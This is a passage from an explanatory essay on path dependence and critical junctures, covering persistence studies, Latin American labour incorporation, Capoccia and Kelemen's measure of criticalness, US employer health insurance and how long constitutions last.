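Berlin was Germany's main air hub before the Second World War. The hub moved to Frankfurt after the country's division left West Berlin an enclave inside East Germany. In *History and Industry Location* (2011), Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf found no evidence that it had returned to Berlin after reunification in 1990. They argued that changes in economic fundamentals did not account for the move, and that the temporary shock of division had shifted the hub from one stable location to another.

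Bleakley and Lin point out that hubs combine sunk costs with increasing returns. A new route creates 50 new one-stop journeys at an airport that already serves 50 cities, but only ten at an airport that serves ten. Airlines therefore have more reason to add flights at the larger hub, and in 1990 Frankfurt had been the larger hub for four decades.

This historical case comes closest to the strong claim, but it covers only one hub in one country. Firms and people also moved west during Germany's division, and they, rather than the hub's own momentum, may account for some of Frankfurt's later advantage.

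### Morgan Kelly's objection

Studies of portage towns belong to a large literature that links modern differences between places to events centuries ago. The economic historian Morgan Kelly questioned much of it in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so a researcher who treats each as an independent observation will overstate the strength of the evidence.

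Suppose a country has 200 districts in ten regions, and the districts in each region are almost identical. If researchers treat the 200 districts as independent, a chance correlation of 0.3 between some medieval event and modern income will appear to be over four standard errors from zero. But the data effectively contain only ten observations, so the correlation is less than one standard error from zero.

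Kelly examined more than two dozen persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map, as real geography does. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable had. A very small p-value in such a study is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, although the historical effects may still be real.

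Statistical methods can answer part of this objection. Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson's *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (2024) confirmed that data with strong spatial correlation produce false findings as readily as trending time series do. It offered tests and corrections for the problem, including a spatial version of comparing changes instead of levels. The rest of the answer depends on study design. A study is much less exposed to the objection if it compares close neighbours and specifies in advance where the effect should be missing. Noise would not be expected to produce a town at the rapids of one river after another and none where the Mississippi has no rapids. Still, the fall line is one continuous feature, and its towns provide fewer independent observations than the number of census tracts suggests.

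The bombing study's evidence of recovery is also fairly robust. The standard error of its 1965 estimate would have to be more than three times as large as reported before the estimate became consistent with no recovery at the usual significance threshold. But bombed and unbombed cities differed by region, because northern cities were hard for bombers to reach. The music experiment avoids this problem because it assigned participants at random to separate worlds.

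### Why some shocks last

In both the Japanese and American cases, the places that were large before the disturbance were large after it. The results seem to conflict because the shock faded in Japan, while history had a lasting effect in the American places. Increasing returns could have helped Hiroshima recover, because everyone knew where the city had been and expected others to return. Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that theories of increasing returns make no clear prediction about recovery from a temporary shock. A city may recover from an atomic bomb because of its geography or because of very strong lock-in, and the bombing data alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

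The bombs did not give a rival city time to grow. Most of them fell within five months, and when Hiroshima's people began to rebuild, no other city had taken over its role.

| Case | What a rival could gain during the disturbance | Cost of going back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed Japanese cities | Little, as most raids fell within five months | Low, since the sites and their advantages remained | Faded within 20 years |
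| German air hub | Four decades of routes and investment | High, since airlines would lose connections | Lasted |
| Platform game, original payoffs | Five periods of use, with nothing stored up | None beyond the usual fee | Faded within a few periods |
| Music worlds | A visible lead in downloads | None, but few people looked further down the list | Lasted for most songs |

A rival's time to grow matters only if it accumulates something during that time. In Hossain and Morgan's game, the worse platform had a monopoly for a third of the market's life but gained nothing that made it more valuable in period six than in period one. Frankfurt's airport, by contrast, built up a network while Germany was divided.

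An early event is also most likely to have a lasting effect when the options are similar enough in quality that either would do, and least likely when one is clearly better and people can see that it is. The best songs recovered from a false ranking, but songs of middling quality did not. People could choose among many similar sites along a flat American river but had fewer good sites in mountainous Japan.

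The historical cases cannot show which of these features is essential, because they tend to occur together. Berlin lost its hub for a long time, to a rival that was accumulating routes, in an industry where both cities were workable locations. An experiment could separate the features by lengthening one platform's initial monopoly, charging players to switch, or letting a platform improve with use. Hossain and Morgan fixed the monopoly at five periods, and Heggedal and Helland used the same length.

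## What makes a political decision a critical juncture

In the studies of cities such as Hiroshima and Augusta, the shock came from outside. Political scientists who study critical junctures mostly ask how people responded to a shock, and whether a different decision would have led to a different outcome. Their best-known case is the entry of organised labour into Latin American politics.

### Labour movements in eight countries

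Around 1900, most Latin American governments treated strikes and unions as a police matter. Over the next half-century, each made a first sustained attempt to give unions a legal place in national life. Collier and Collier, in *Shaping the Political Arena*, call this the incorporation of the labour movement and treat it as a critical juncture. They compare eight countries in four pairs.

The countries differed in who carried out the incorporation and why. In Brazil and Chile, state officials used labour law to supervise unions and keep them out of party politics. In the other six, a party or political movement sought workers' support, though with different allies and ambitions.

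| Countries and periods | How labour entered politics | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil 1930–45, Chile 1920–31 | The state created legal, supervised unions and kept parties away from them | Several parties, increasingly polarised |
| Uruguay 1903–16, Colombia 1930–45 | One of two traditional parties courted workers' votes but had weak ties to unions | The same two parties stayed dominant |
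| Argentina 1943–55, Peru 1939–48 | A populist party mobilised workers and built strong ties to unions | Stalemate between that party and opponents who kept it from power |
| Mexico 1917–40, Venezuela 1935–48 | A populist party mobilised peasants as well as workers | Stable party systems, with labour tied to a party of the centre |

In Brazil, Getúlio Vargas's government gave unions legal recognition and controlled them closely. When competitive elections returned in 1945, no broad centre party had workers' firm loyalty. Parties competed for it, politics polarised, and the army took power in 1964. In Mexico, Lázaro Cárdenas, president in the late 1930s, organised workers and peasants inside the ruling party. His more conservative successors inherited this support, and the party held the presidency until 2000. Argentina's army overthrew Juan Perón in 1955 and kept his party out of most elections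 until 1973, but his followers remained too numerous for anyone to govern easily without them.

Argentina was much richer and more urban than Peru, so their level of development is unlikely to explain why both ended in stalemate. Their similar experience of incorporation is a more likely explanation. But the comparison doesn't show whether Vargas could have done what Cárdenas did. Collier and Collier wrote that leaders had "considerable discretion" in some critical junctures, while in others the apparent choice was "deeply embedded in antecedent conditions", meaning the circumstances that existed beforehand.

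### How open the choice has to be

The political scientist James Mahoney, who studied regimes in Central America, emphasized choice more. He defined a critical juncture as a point at which actors adopt one of two or more options, after which it becomes progressively harder to return to that point. He also required the event that starts a path-dependent sequence to be contingent.

In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event contingent if it was not expected, given some well-specified theory or body of knowledge. Like Arthur's definition of small events, this definition makes contingency depend on the observer, since a better theory could make the same event predictable.

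For Capoccia and Kelemen, whether a decision was contingent depends on the options people had. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wanted historians to study "what happened in the context of what could have happened". A contingent decision in this sense need not be random or surprising. Suppose a president could resign in a crisis, but nobody expects her to. If she stays, her decision is not contingent if the word means unexpected, but it is contingent in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense because resigning was a real option.

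"The Study of Critical Junctures" (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's decisions are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome a researcher wants to explain. The period must be short relative to the process it starts, so a decade could be a critical juncture for a process that lasts a century but not for one that lasts a year. Decisions must also be more likely to affect the outcome during the period than before or after it.

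The definition needs an "outcome of interest" because a juncture is critical for a particular institution, not for a country in general. A crisis may remake a party system while leaving the courts and the civil service unchanged. A single institution can also face a critical juncture during an otherwise stable period.

The concept of a critical juncture excludes tipping points, at which a cause that has been building for years crosses a threshold. If population growth steadily overloads a pension system, the eventual collapse may be sudden, but its probability rises gradually and no short period gives decision-makers unusual influence. Long crises are also doubtful candidates, because constraints on decision-makers tend to return over time. Collier and Collier's incorporation periods, for example, lasted between nine and twenty-three years.

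Decision-makers can matter even in a case like Arthur's island. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that politicians determined which side of the road much of Europe drives on. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794 after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland, Italy and elsewhere. Network effects can explain why drivers there still keep right, but conquest had more to do with the original choice of right over left.

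### Probability jump and temporal leverage

When historians disagree about which of two episodes was the critical one, each can usually show that the favoured episode had some effect. Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures for comparing them. The probability jump is the increase in the probability of the eventual outcome, counted from its lowest point immediately before or during the juncture. Temporal leverage is the time between the end of the juncture and the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture. They combine the two as follows:

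criticalness = [(P_after − P_low) / (1 − ln P_after)] × ln(T_after / T_juncture)

P_low is the outcome's lowest probability, and P_after is its probability once the juncture is over. T_juncture and T_after are the lengths of time during and after the juncture. Dividing by 1 − ln P_after gives a higher score to a juncture that leaves the outcome nearly certain. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of temporal leverage prevents very old events from scoring highly just because of their age.

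In a hypothetical country, the dictator has died and a constitutional convention meets for a year. It chooses a federal state over a unitary one, and forty years later the country is still federal. A historian puts the probability of this outcome at 0.2 before the convention and 0.8 after it. The probability jump is 0.6, and the temporal leverage is 40. The first part of the formula is 0.6 / 1.22, or 0.49, and the logarithm of 40 is 3.69. The score is their product, 1.81.

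The table compares this with three other invented episodes.

| Hypothetical episode | Lowest probability | Probability after | Probability jump | Temporal leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year convention, outcome 40 years later | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40 | 1.81 |
| Ten years of talks with the same result | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Two-month court case, 5 years before the outcome | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.31 |
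| One-year convention that narrowly keeps the unitary state | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 40 | 1.75 |

The ten-year talks score lower because actors' choices took longer to have the same effect. The court case was short, but the federal state was already likely.

In the last row, the outcome of interest is that the state is still unitary after forty years. Its probability was 0.9 before the convention, fell to 0.3 when federalists seemed about to win, and recovered to 0.85 when delegates narrowly rejected their plan. Comparing only the probabilities before and after the convention would show a slight fall and suggest that the convention hardly mattered. Measuring from the lowest point shows how close the state came to changing. Capoccia and Kelemen call such an episode a near miss and count it as a critical juncture, because wide-ranging change was possible and actors considered and rejected it.

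They do not expect historians to calculate scores, because nobody can assign precise probabilities to events that happened once. The formula is meant to expose assumptions that rival accounts already make, but even then it can give odd results. If the historian looks at the federal state after eighty years instead of forty, temporal leverage doubles and the score rises to 2.15, though the convention is the same. The historian should then also lower the probability, since a state is less likely to stay federal for eighty years than for forty.

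Temporal leverage also changes meaning in their own example, Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933. They compare a one-month juncture with a regime that lasted twelve years, a ratio of 144. But the formula counts the time until an outcome, not how long the outcome lasts. If the outcome is a consolidated dictatorship, which Hitler had by August 1934, the ratio is about 18. Both ratios are high, but the difference could decide a dispute about a closer case.

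### Necessary and sufficient events

García-Montoya and Mahoney define a critical event as one that is contingent and causally important for an outcome in a particular case. They assess importance without using durations, by imagining many possible versions of history and asking how often the event and the outcome occur together. An event is necessary to the extent that the outcome fails to occur without it, and sufficient to the extent that the outcome follows from it.

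A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one of these dimensions and well above zero on both. The second requirement excludes trivial conditions. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire but almost never sufficient, so it does not explain why a particular house burned.

Suppose that delegates in the hypothetical convention vote for federalism in 30 of 100 possible versions of history. The vote is 70 per cent contingent, because it doesn't happen in the other 70. If the country ends up federal in 24 of the 30 versions with the vote, the vote is 80 per cent sufficient. If the country becomes federal anyway in 7 of the 70 versions without it, the vote is 90 per cent necessary. With these values, the vote easily qualifies as a critical juncture.

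An event can be an essential step and still fail this test. Capoccia and Kelemen discuss two decisions that helped turn the treaties of the European Union into something like a constitution. One was to include Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. The article allows national courts to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. According to a study they quote, a low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the member states did not foresee its effects. It produced a steady flow of cases, which let the European court build up precedents and gave national judges an ally in domestic disputes.

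In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law creates rights for individuals in national courts and takes precedence over national law. These doctrines were indispensable, but the court had a constant interest in extending European law and plenty of opportunities, so it might well have established them later. National courts and governments also did not fully accept them until 1979. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that the adoption of Article 177 was a critical juncture and that the rulings arguably were not. García-Montoya and Mahoney's approach could lead to the same conclusion, because the doctrines were necessary but the rulings were neither very surprising nor the only chance to establish them.

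European law is also a plausible case for a rival explanation, in which many small, ordinary causes push in the same direction and add up to a large change. García-Montoya and Mahoney recommend testing every claim about a critical event against a gradualist account of the same outcome. They leave open how often each kind of explanation is better.

### What earlier conditions decide

A choice that looks open may already have been decided. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued in 2010 that countries often enter a shared crisis with differences that matter later, which they call critical antecedents. These differences produce the result only in combination with what people do during the crisis.

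The *Introduction* to Collier and Munck's (2022) edited volume summarises James Robinson's analysis of European colonisation. The colonisation of the Americas created new opportunities for wealth and power across the Atlantic, which Britain approached with a constitutional monarchy and Spain and Portugal with absolute ones. The density and organisation of indigenous societies also differed from place to place. The same shock therefore led to different institutions in North America and Spanish America, with lasting effects on prosperity. This did not require many colonists to make unlikely decisions.

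Hillel Soifer separated two kinds of cause that accounts of critical junctures often mix together. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints and make change possible. Productive conditions determine which change happens. In the hypothetical country, the dictator's death is the permissive condition, because it removes the person who could veto a new constitution. The productive condition is an alliance of regional parties strong enough to win the vote. The parties can get the constitution they want only if they are this strong when the dictator dies. The permissive condition also sets the length of the juncture, which ends when someone regains the power to block change.

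This helps explain why large crises often change little, and why long-standing pressure for reform can suddenly succeed. It does not show how much choice anyone had. The country's geography might have made the alliance inevitable, or one party leader might have agreed to it at the last minute. Soifer described himself as agnostic about the relative importance of structure and agency.

In his handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia accepts that earlier conditions limit the options but argues that they may not determine the result, partly because favourable conditions can exist for decades without anyone exploiting them. He cites Thomas Ertman's study of the Reform Act of 1832, which changed how Britain elected its parliament. Ordinary people and members of the elite had demanded reform since the middle of the eighteenth century. Their demands had grown stronger during economic distress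 or budget crises and weaker during prosperity or national emergencies. Ertman attributed the reform to a series of political decisions between 1827 and 1835, especially those of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington.

Conditions may also favour a change that narrowly fails. When several groups bargain, they may agree on something none of them wanted, so a researcher who knew their interests perfectly still could not work out the outcome. In all these situations, Capoccia thinks researchers must study the bargaining itself.

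Slater and Simmons reasonably reply that individual bargains are hard to generalise from, while antecedent conditions can be compared across countries. A study of antecedents can explain why a group of countries divided as it did, but it is less useful for judging whether one of them could have gone the other way. The test for a single decision with lasting consequences requires that judgement, because two of its conditions are that alternatives were open and that few actors made the choice.

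### Recognising a juncture while it is happening

Collier and Munck defend an older definition in which a critical juncture is a rapid, large-scale and discontinuous change that leaves a lasting legacy. They treat the degree of contingency as something to discover in each case. The opening chapter of their volume, by David Collier, sets out five steps for studying one. Latin American labour provides an example of each:

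- Antecedent conditions are the economic, social and political features that set the limits of later change, such as the power of landowners and the size of the urban workforce.
- A cleavage or shock precedes and triggers the juncture. Here it was the growing conflict between workers and the established order.
- The critical juncture is the period of change, in this case incorporation.
- During the aftermath, opponents contest the change and either reverse it or come to accept it. Conservative opponents removed the governments that had courted labour in Argentina, Peru and Venezuela.
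- The legacy here is the type of party system.

The aftermath matters because an event that seems dramatic at the time can have little lasting effect. The sociologist and political scientist Sidney Tarrow compared the protests of the late 1960s in France, Italy and the United States. France had the most explosive crisis, but a conservative reaction reversed most of the changes that followed. The protests had a longer and wider influence on politics in Italy and the United States.

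Defining a juncture by its legacy also gives researchers a point at which to stop tracing causes, which they could otherwise follow back indefinitely. Robinson, for example, traces the difference between British and Iberian institutions to the collapse of the Western Roman Empire. If a juncture must be a sharp break that produced a self-sustaining result, a researcher can begin at the break. A definition based on open choice limits the search for a different reason, because if actors could have chosen differently, their earlier circumstances do not fully explain what they did.

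The legacy definition makes it hard to identify a juncture as it happens. Orfeo Fioretos, in a 2023 review of Collier and Munck's volume, notes that one contributor, Taylor Boas, tells researchers to let considerable time pass before they fully evaluate a recent case. Another, Timothy Scully, warns that impatience will produce "false positives". It is unclear how much time is enough, since Collier and Collier themselves accept that every legacy must eventually end. The definition also groups decisions that could have gone either way with changes that nobody could have prevented, provided that both lasted. And it excludes near misses, though a country that almost changed course may be as informative as one that did.

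Capoccia and Kelemen's definition avoids these problems, but applying it in the present requires a forecast, because it counts only choices with an unusually high chance of affecting a later outcome. Observers can see whether leaders are debating several options, whether groups that normally block change have lost power, and whether a few people could settle the matter, but not whether the decision will last. They have to judge that from what tends to keep an outcome in place, such as increasing returns or the power of those who benefit. Anyone who asks in 2026 whether decisions about frontier AI form a critical juncture has to make this kind of forecast.

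People can also fail to notice that a choice is open. The governments that accepted Article 177 could have left it out, but they did not foresee its consequences, so they had no reason to think they were at a critical juncture. The opposite mistake, seeing a juncture where there is none, is probably more common, because many decisions feel momentous in a crisis. If a definition allows junctures to end in no change, this mistake is hard to correct afterwards, because someone who declared a juncture that came to nothing can always call it a near miss. The claim of a near miss should meet the same standard of evidence as a claim about change, with proof that people seriously considered another option and came close to taking it.

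The two definitions differ mainly over episodes that were open or left a legacy, but not both. A decision that meets all five conditions set out earlier qualifies under either definition. The legacy definition is more useful to a historian explaining why countries differ, because it starts from something that needs explaining. It can't guide someone making a decision now, because a decision's legacy becomes clear only long afterward.

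### Testing a claim about a choice

Calling a decision critical implies that another decision was possible and would have had different lasting consequences. Both implications are counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened under other circumstances. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend strict limits on such counterfactuals.

Under the "minimal-rewrite rule", researchers should change as little of history as possible when they imagine a different outcome. They should consider only options that were available at the time, that decision-makers discussed and that narrowly lost. They could ask what would have happened if three delegates in the hypothetical convention had voted the other way, but not what would have happened if the country had been an island. The rule also excludes effects so distant that other things would certainly have changed in the meantime. Mahoney adds that the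 alternative should be one that theory would have led us to expect.

There may be as much evidence about the rejected options as about the chosen one, because minutes, letters and diaries record both. Capoccia describes the researcher's task as finding out who the main decision-makers were, which choices they really had, how close they came to choosing differently, and what would probably have followed if they had.

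*Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, by the historian Henry Ashby Turner, examines the decision to make Hitler chancellor of Germany in January 1933. Turner thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible, so he compared Hitler's appointment with the realistic alternative, a military regime. Hardly more than a dozen people decided the matter. Turner concluded from documents, many of them previously unavailable, that they were free to follow their own preferences and were not forced by powerful interests behind the scenes.

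He also argued that a military government could have lasted. The army was able to keep public order, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi vote was falling. This part of the case is less certain, because documents can show what a politician considered in January 1933 but not how a military regime would have coped with the following twelve years. Studies of this kind usually give better evidence that a choice was open than that its consequences would have lasted.

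Comparing countries can provide some evidence of what would have followed from a different choice, because an outcome that one country did not experience may have occurred in another that faced a similar crisis. A historian of Mexico who wonders what would have followed from state-controlled incorporation can look at Brazil, though the two countries differed in other ways as well. The cases may also influence one another. Politicians who had watched democracy collapse in Italy or Germany could change their behaviour, so a later crisis elsewhere was not an independent case.

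Choosing cases by their outcome can spoil a comparison. Suppose a researcher studies ten democracies that collapsed and finds that in eight of them the main conservative party had negotiated with extremists. The negotiations look decisive, but the researcher knows nothing about democracies that faced similar crises and survived. If conservatives negotiated in eight out of ten of those too, the talks made no visible difference. If they did so in only two, there is much stronger reason to suspect that the talks contributed to collapse. For this reason, Capoccia's work on Europe between the wars includes democracies that survived. Near misses are valuable partly because they supply such cases.

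A comparison can also mislead if an earlier condition caused both the decision and the later outcome. David Waldner, another contributor to Collier and Munck's volume, calls this a backdoor path. In Latin America, powerful landowners might have led states to control unions instead of courting workers, and might separately have made later politics more polarised. The type of incorporation would then coincide with the type of party system without causing it. Tracing the steps between them does not rule this out, because the landowners could have influenced every step.

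Evidence that a choice was open helps with this problem. If a few votes or one person's change of mind settled the decision, earlier conditions did not fully control it, and a backdoor path is less likely. Such evidence is therefore useful even to researchers who leave openness out of their definition of a critical juncture. It does not rule out a backdoor path, though, because landowners might have made one side more likely to win without making its victory certain.

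## How institutions persist and how they change

Historians who show that a decision could have gone the other way still have to explain why its result lasted. A parliament that passes a law can repeal it the following year, and the politicians who fought for it eventually retire. If the law is still in force fifty years later, something has kept people obeying it, paying for it and defending it. This reproduction mechanism often differs from the reason for the original choice.

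The US Federal Reserve, for example, has twelve regional banks, unlike the central banks of other countries. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) traces this to the influence of national banks and clearing houses on the law that created it in 1913. But that influence does not explain why the twelve banks are still there. David suggests three general reasons why organisations keep old arrangements. People coordinate by expecting others to do what they did last time, even if the first occasion was down to luck. An organisation's ways of passing on information resemble durable equipment, which is expensive to replace. Its rules also have to fit together, so changing one may mean changing several.

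### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Pierson argued that reinforcement is at least as common in politics as in markets, and gave four reasons.

First, political action is mostly collective. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job alone, but a voter who wants a new party needs many others to want it too. Because a losing party or coalition may get nothing, people try to back the one they expect others to back. Organisers also have to spend heavily before a group can support itself, which favours existing groups. Pierson's evidence includes Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had each at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that size for at least five decades. Large organisations can therefore be very durable, but some may have lasted because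 the interests that first attracted members never went away.

Politics also has many binding rules, and a citizen usually can't opt out of a law the way a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. People therefore acquire skills, form relationships and make plans that suit the existing rules, and they would lose some of that investment if the rules changed. The economic historian Douglass North observed that if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates.

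The third reason is that groups can use power to get more power. A group that wins office can rewrite electoral rules or policies in its own favour, so a small advantage may become a large one. Its opponents may eventually stop resisting because they expect to lose, and without open conflict the inequality is harder to see.

It is hard to tell whether a government policy works. A firm can look at its profits, but a government has no comparable measure, and a policy's effects may take years to appear. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in ways that confirm what they already believe, so a mistaken view can last a long time.

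Pierson also thought that political mistakes were harder to correct than commercial ones. Liebowitz and Margolis had argued that investors can profit by rescuing a neglected technology, but nobody can own a better constitution and profit when it is adopted. Elected politicians have little reason to pursue benefits that will arrive after they leave office. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension scheme, because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Many institutions are also deliberately hard to change, because their designers expect rivals to take power one day. Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, though he thought governments would seldom manage this when switching costs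 are high.

These are reasons to expect reinforcement, but Pierson acknowledged that testing for it is difficult. Researchers usually have few comparable countries and many possible causes, so a particular claim of reinforcement needs evidence about the mechanism.

### Four mechanisms and how they fail

*Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of explanation for why an institution persists. Each implies a different way for the institution to end.

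| Mechanism | Why the institution lasts | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | People calculate that keeping it is better than switching | More competition, or learning that an alternative is better |
| Function | A larger system depends on it | A shock that changes what the system needs |
| Power | Those who benefit are strong enough to defend it | They weaken, or their opponents grow stronger |
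| Legitimacy | People believe it is right or appropriate | Their values or beliefs change |

Predicting how a shock will affect an institution requires knowing what sustains it. A war that ruins the landowning class could destroy an institution that depends on the landowners' power, but it might not affect one that depends on popular belief. An institution may also have created its own support. A group that was weak when a law passed can grow strong enough because of the law to defend it.

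Functional explanations need the most care. To claim that an institution arose or survives because hospitals need it, a researcher must show how that need leads people to maintain it. Showing that hospitals depend on it is not enough. Sarigil, in *Showing the path to path dependence*, adds habit as a separate mechanism, in which people repeat a practice without weighing its benefits or asking whether it is right.

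### Employer health insurance in the United States

American health insurance shows all four mechanisms. The federal government restricted wage increases during the Second World War, but the Stabilization Act of October 1942 exempted reasonable insurance and pension benefits, so employers who could not attract scarce workers with higher pay could offer them health cover. In 1943 the tax authorities ruled that employees owed no income tax on the premiums their employers paid for group policies, and Congress put the exemption into the tax code in 1954. About one American in ten had hospital insurance in 1940, and about half had it by 1950.

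Wage controls had ended by the end of 1946, so they cannot explain why employer insurance kept growing after that. The tax exemption still gave workers and firms a reason to prefer employer insurance, which is Mahoney's utility mechanism. If an employee pays 30 per cent tax on extra income, $1,000 in wages leaves her $700 to spend on insurance, while her employer can spend the full $1,000 on premiums. If she buys a policy alone, she also loses the group rate.

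Employer insurance then became part of a larger system. In 1965 Congress created Medicare for older people and Medicaid for many poor people, the groups least likely to have insurance through a job. These programs relieved much of the pressure for a universal public scheme. Hospitals also came to rely on employer plans, which generally pay them more than Medicare does for the same treatment, so replacing those plans would mean finding that money elsewhere.

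Employer health insurance also created groups with the power to defend it. Insurers had a large business to protect, and unions could show their members the benefits they had won. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a 40 per cent tax on the most expensive employer plans, due to start in 2018. Business groups and unions opposed it. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it.

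Legitimacy had the same effect, because many workers believed they had earned their health cover. During the debate over the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama repeatedly promised that people who liked their health plan could keep it.

The order of events mattered too. In a comparison of Britain, Canada and the United States that Pierson cites, Jacob Hacker argued that public insurance becomes much harder to introduce once private plans cover much of the population. Harry Truman proposed a national scheme in 1945, when most Americans still had no insurance to lose, but Congress did not pass it. Bill Clinton's 1993 plan, which relied on employers to provide most of the cover, also failed.

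The wartime decisions may have mattered less than this account suggests. Congress had already left health insurance out of the Social Security Act of 1935, doctors' organisations opposed a public scheme, and hospitals had been selling prepaid plans since 1929. Employer insurance might have become dominant without the wage controls, though more slowly. The evidence that employer insurance reinforced itself and became hard to reverse is much stronger than the evidence that a few officials decided the outcome in 1942 and 1943.

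### When each step provokes the next

An early event can also have distant effects without reinforcement. Mahoney calls this a reactive sequence, a chain in which each event is a response to the one before it. His example is Jack Goldstone's explanation of industrialisation in England. The English were short of wood, so they burned coal for heat. When the coal near the surface ran out, miners dug deeper and the mines flooded. Engineers built steam engines to pump out the water. Better engines made coal cheaper, cheap coal made iron cheaper, and both helped make railways possible. Each step mattered because of the problem or opportunity it created.

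Argentina's labour politics also fits this pattern, because much of the legacy came from the reaction of Perón's opponents. A reactive sequence can give a decision lasting consequences even if people soon reverse it, so the decision need not meet two of the five conditions listed earlier, that it be reinforced and that it be hard to reverse. But a long chain is fragile, like a legacy that has to keep reproducing itself, because it breaks if any step fails to lead to the next. Mahoney required events to follow a relatively deterministic pattern once a contingent event has started the sequence. In a self-reinforcing process, the growing advantage of the chosen path explains why events become more predictable. A reactive sequence has no such general explanation, so a historian has to show separately why each step made the next one likely.

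### Large change without a decisive moment

Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and Mahoney himself have criticised the idea that history consists of short periods of choice followed by long periods of stability. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that slow changes can be as important as abrupt ones. Three kinds of gradual change are especially easy to miss, because the original institution stays in place:

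- In layering, reformers add new rules beside the old ones. A government that dares not cut public pensions might subsidise private savings accounts instead. If younger workers gradually move to the accounts, the public scheme may lose much of its importance without anyone abolishing it.
- In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and by 2024 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about 30 per cent.
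- In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose. Thelen's example is German apprenticeship. A law of 1897 gave organisations of craftsmen control over training, partly to strengthen conservative artisans against the socialist labour movement. Unions later gained a role in running the system, and it became a basis for their cooperation with employers.

The kind of change that occurs depends partly on whether an institution's defenders can block new rules and partly on how much freedom people have in applying existing ones. If defenders can block changes and the rules are strict, reformers tend to add a layer. If defenders can block changes but enforcement is loose, opponents can let the institution decay by not updating it. Conversion is more likely where defenders are weak and the rules leave room for interpretation.

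The American health system has changed through both layering and drift. Medicare and Medicaid added public programmes alongside employer insurance without replacing it. Since then, many employers have raised deductibles, the amounts patients must pay before insurance contributes. A worker may still have employer insurance, but with much less protection against an ordinary medical bill than her grandfather had.

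The formal survival of a decision can therefore be poor evidence that it still has its original effect. ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* describes how Hungary amended its constitution in 2025 so that the prosecutor general no longer has to be a career prosecutor, which lets the government appoint political figures. The constitution is still in force, but it no longer contains this limit on political power. Conversely, a formally new constitution can differ little from the old one. According to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution, whereas South Korea has repeatedly rewritten its constitution through amendments.

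### Whether gradual change stays within limits

Pierson answers this criticism by arguing that path-dependent institutions still change, but that the change is "bounded" until something weakens or overwhelms the mechanisms that sustain them. North similarly described path dependence as a way to "narrow conceptually the choice set", not as a story of inevitability. People still have choices at every stage, but some options that were once realistic no longer are.

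American health reform is a good example of bounded change. Between 1965 and 2010, Congress greatly expanded public insurance and regulated private insurance more closely, but most people of working age continued to get their cover through a job. German apprenticeship is harder to classify. Its form has persisted, since training still takes place largely inside firms, as it did in 1897, but it has come to support the labour movement that its founders wanted to weaken. Whether this counts as bounded change depends on whether the legacy is the method of training or the distribution of power.

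The reply that change is bounded risks explaining everything, because almost any change short of a revolution fits that description. To make the claim testable, its proponents have to specify in advance which options are closed and which mechanism closes them. If the tax exemption keeps employer insurance in place, for example, we would expect employers to stop offering it if Congress removed the exemption. If they continued, some other mechanism would have to explain why.

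The gradualists have a similar problem, since a slow transformation may turn out to consist of several decisive moments. The public role of unions in German training, for instance, depended on particular laws that could have failed. Both sides can often describe the same history accurately. Their disagreement matters most to people trying to influence the outcome, because if the gradualists are right, those who lose when an institution is founded still have later chances to change what it does.

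### How long constitutions last

National constitutions provide a rough base rate for how long deliberate, fundamental decisions survive. People write them to last and usually make them harder to change than ordinary laws. Elkins and colleagues collected the constitutional history of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except the United Kingdom. They counted a constitution as new when its drafters had bypassed the old one's amendment procedure. Of 792 constitutional systems, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force.

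Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half were likely to be gone by age 18, and only 19 per cent would reach 50. About 7 per cent did not last two years. The average lifespan was 10.2 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, later put the median lifespan at 19 years.

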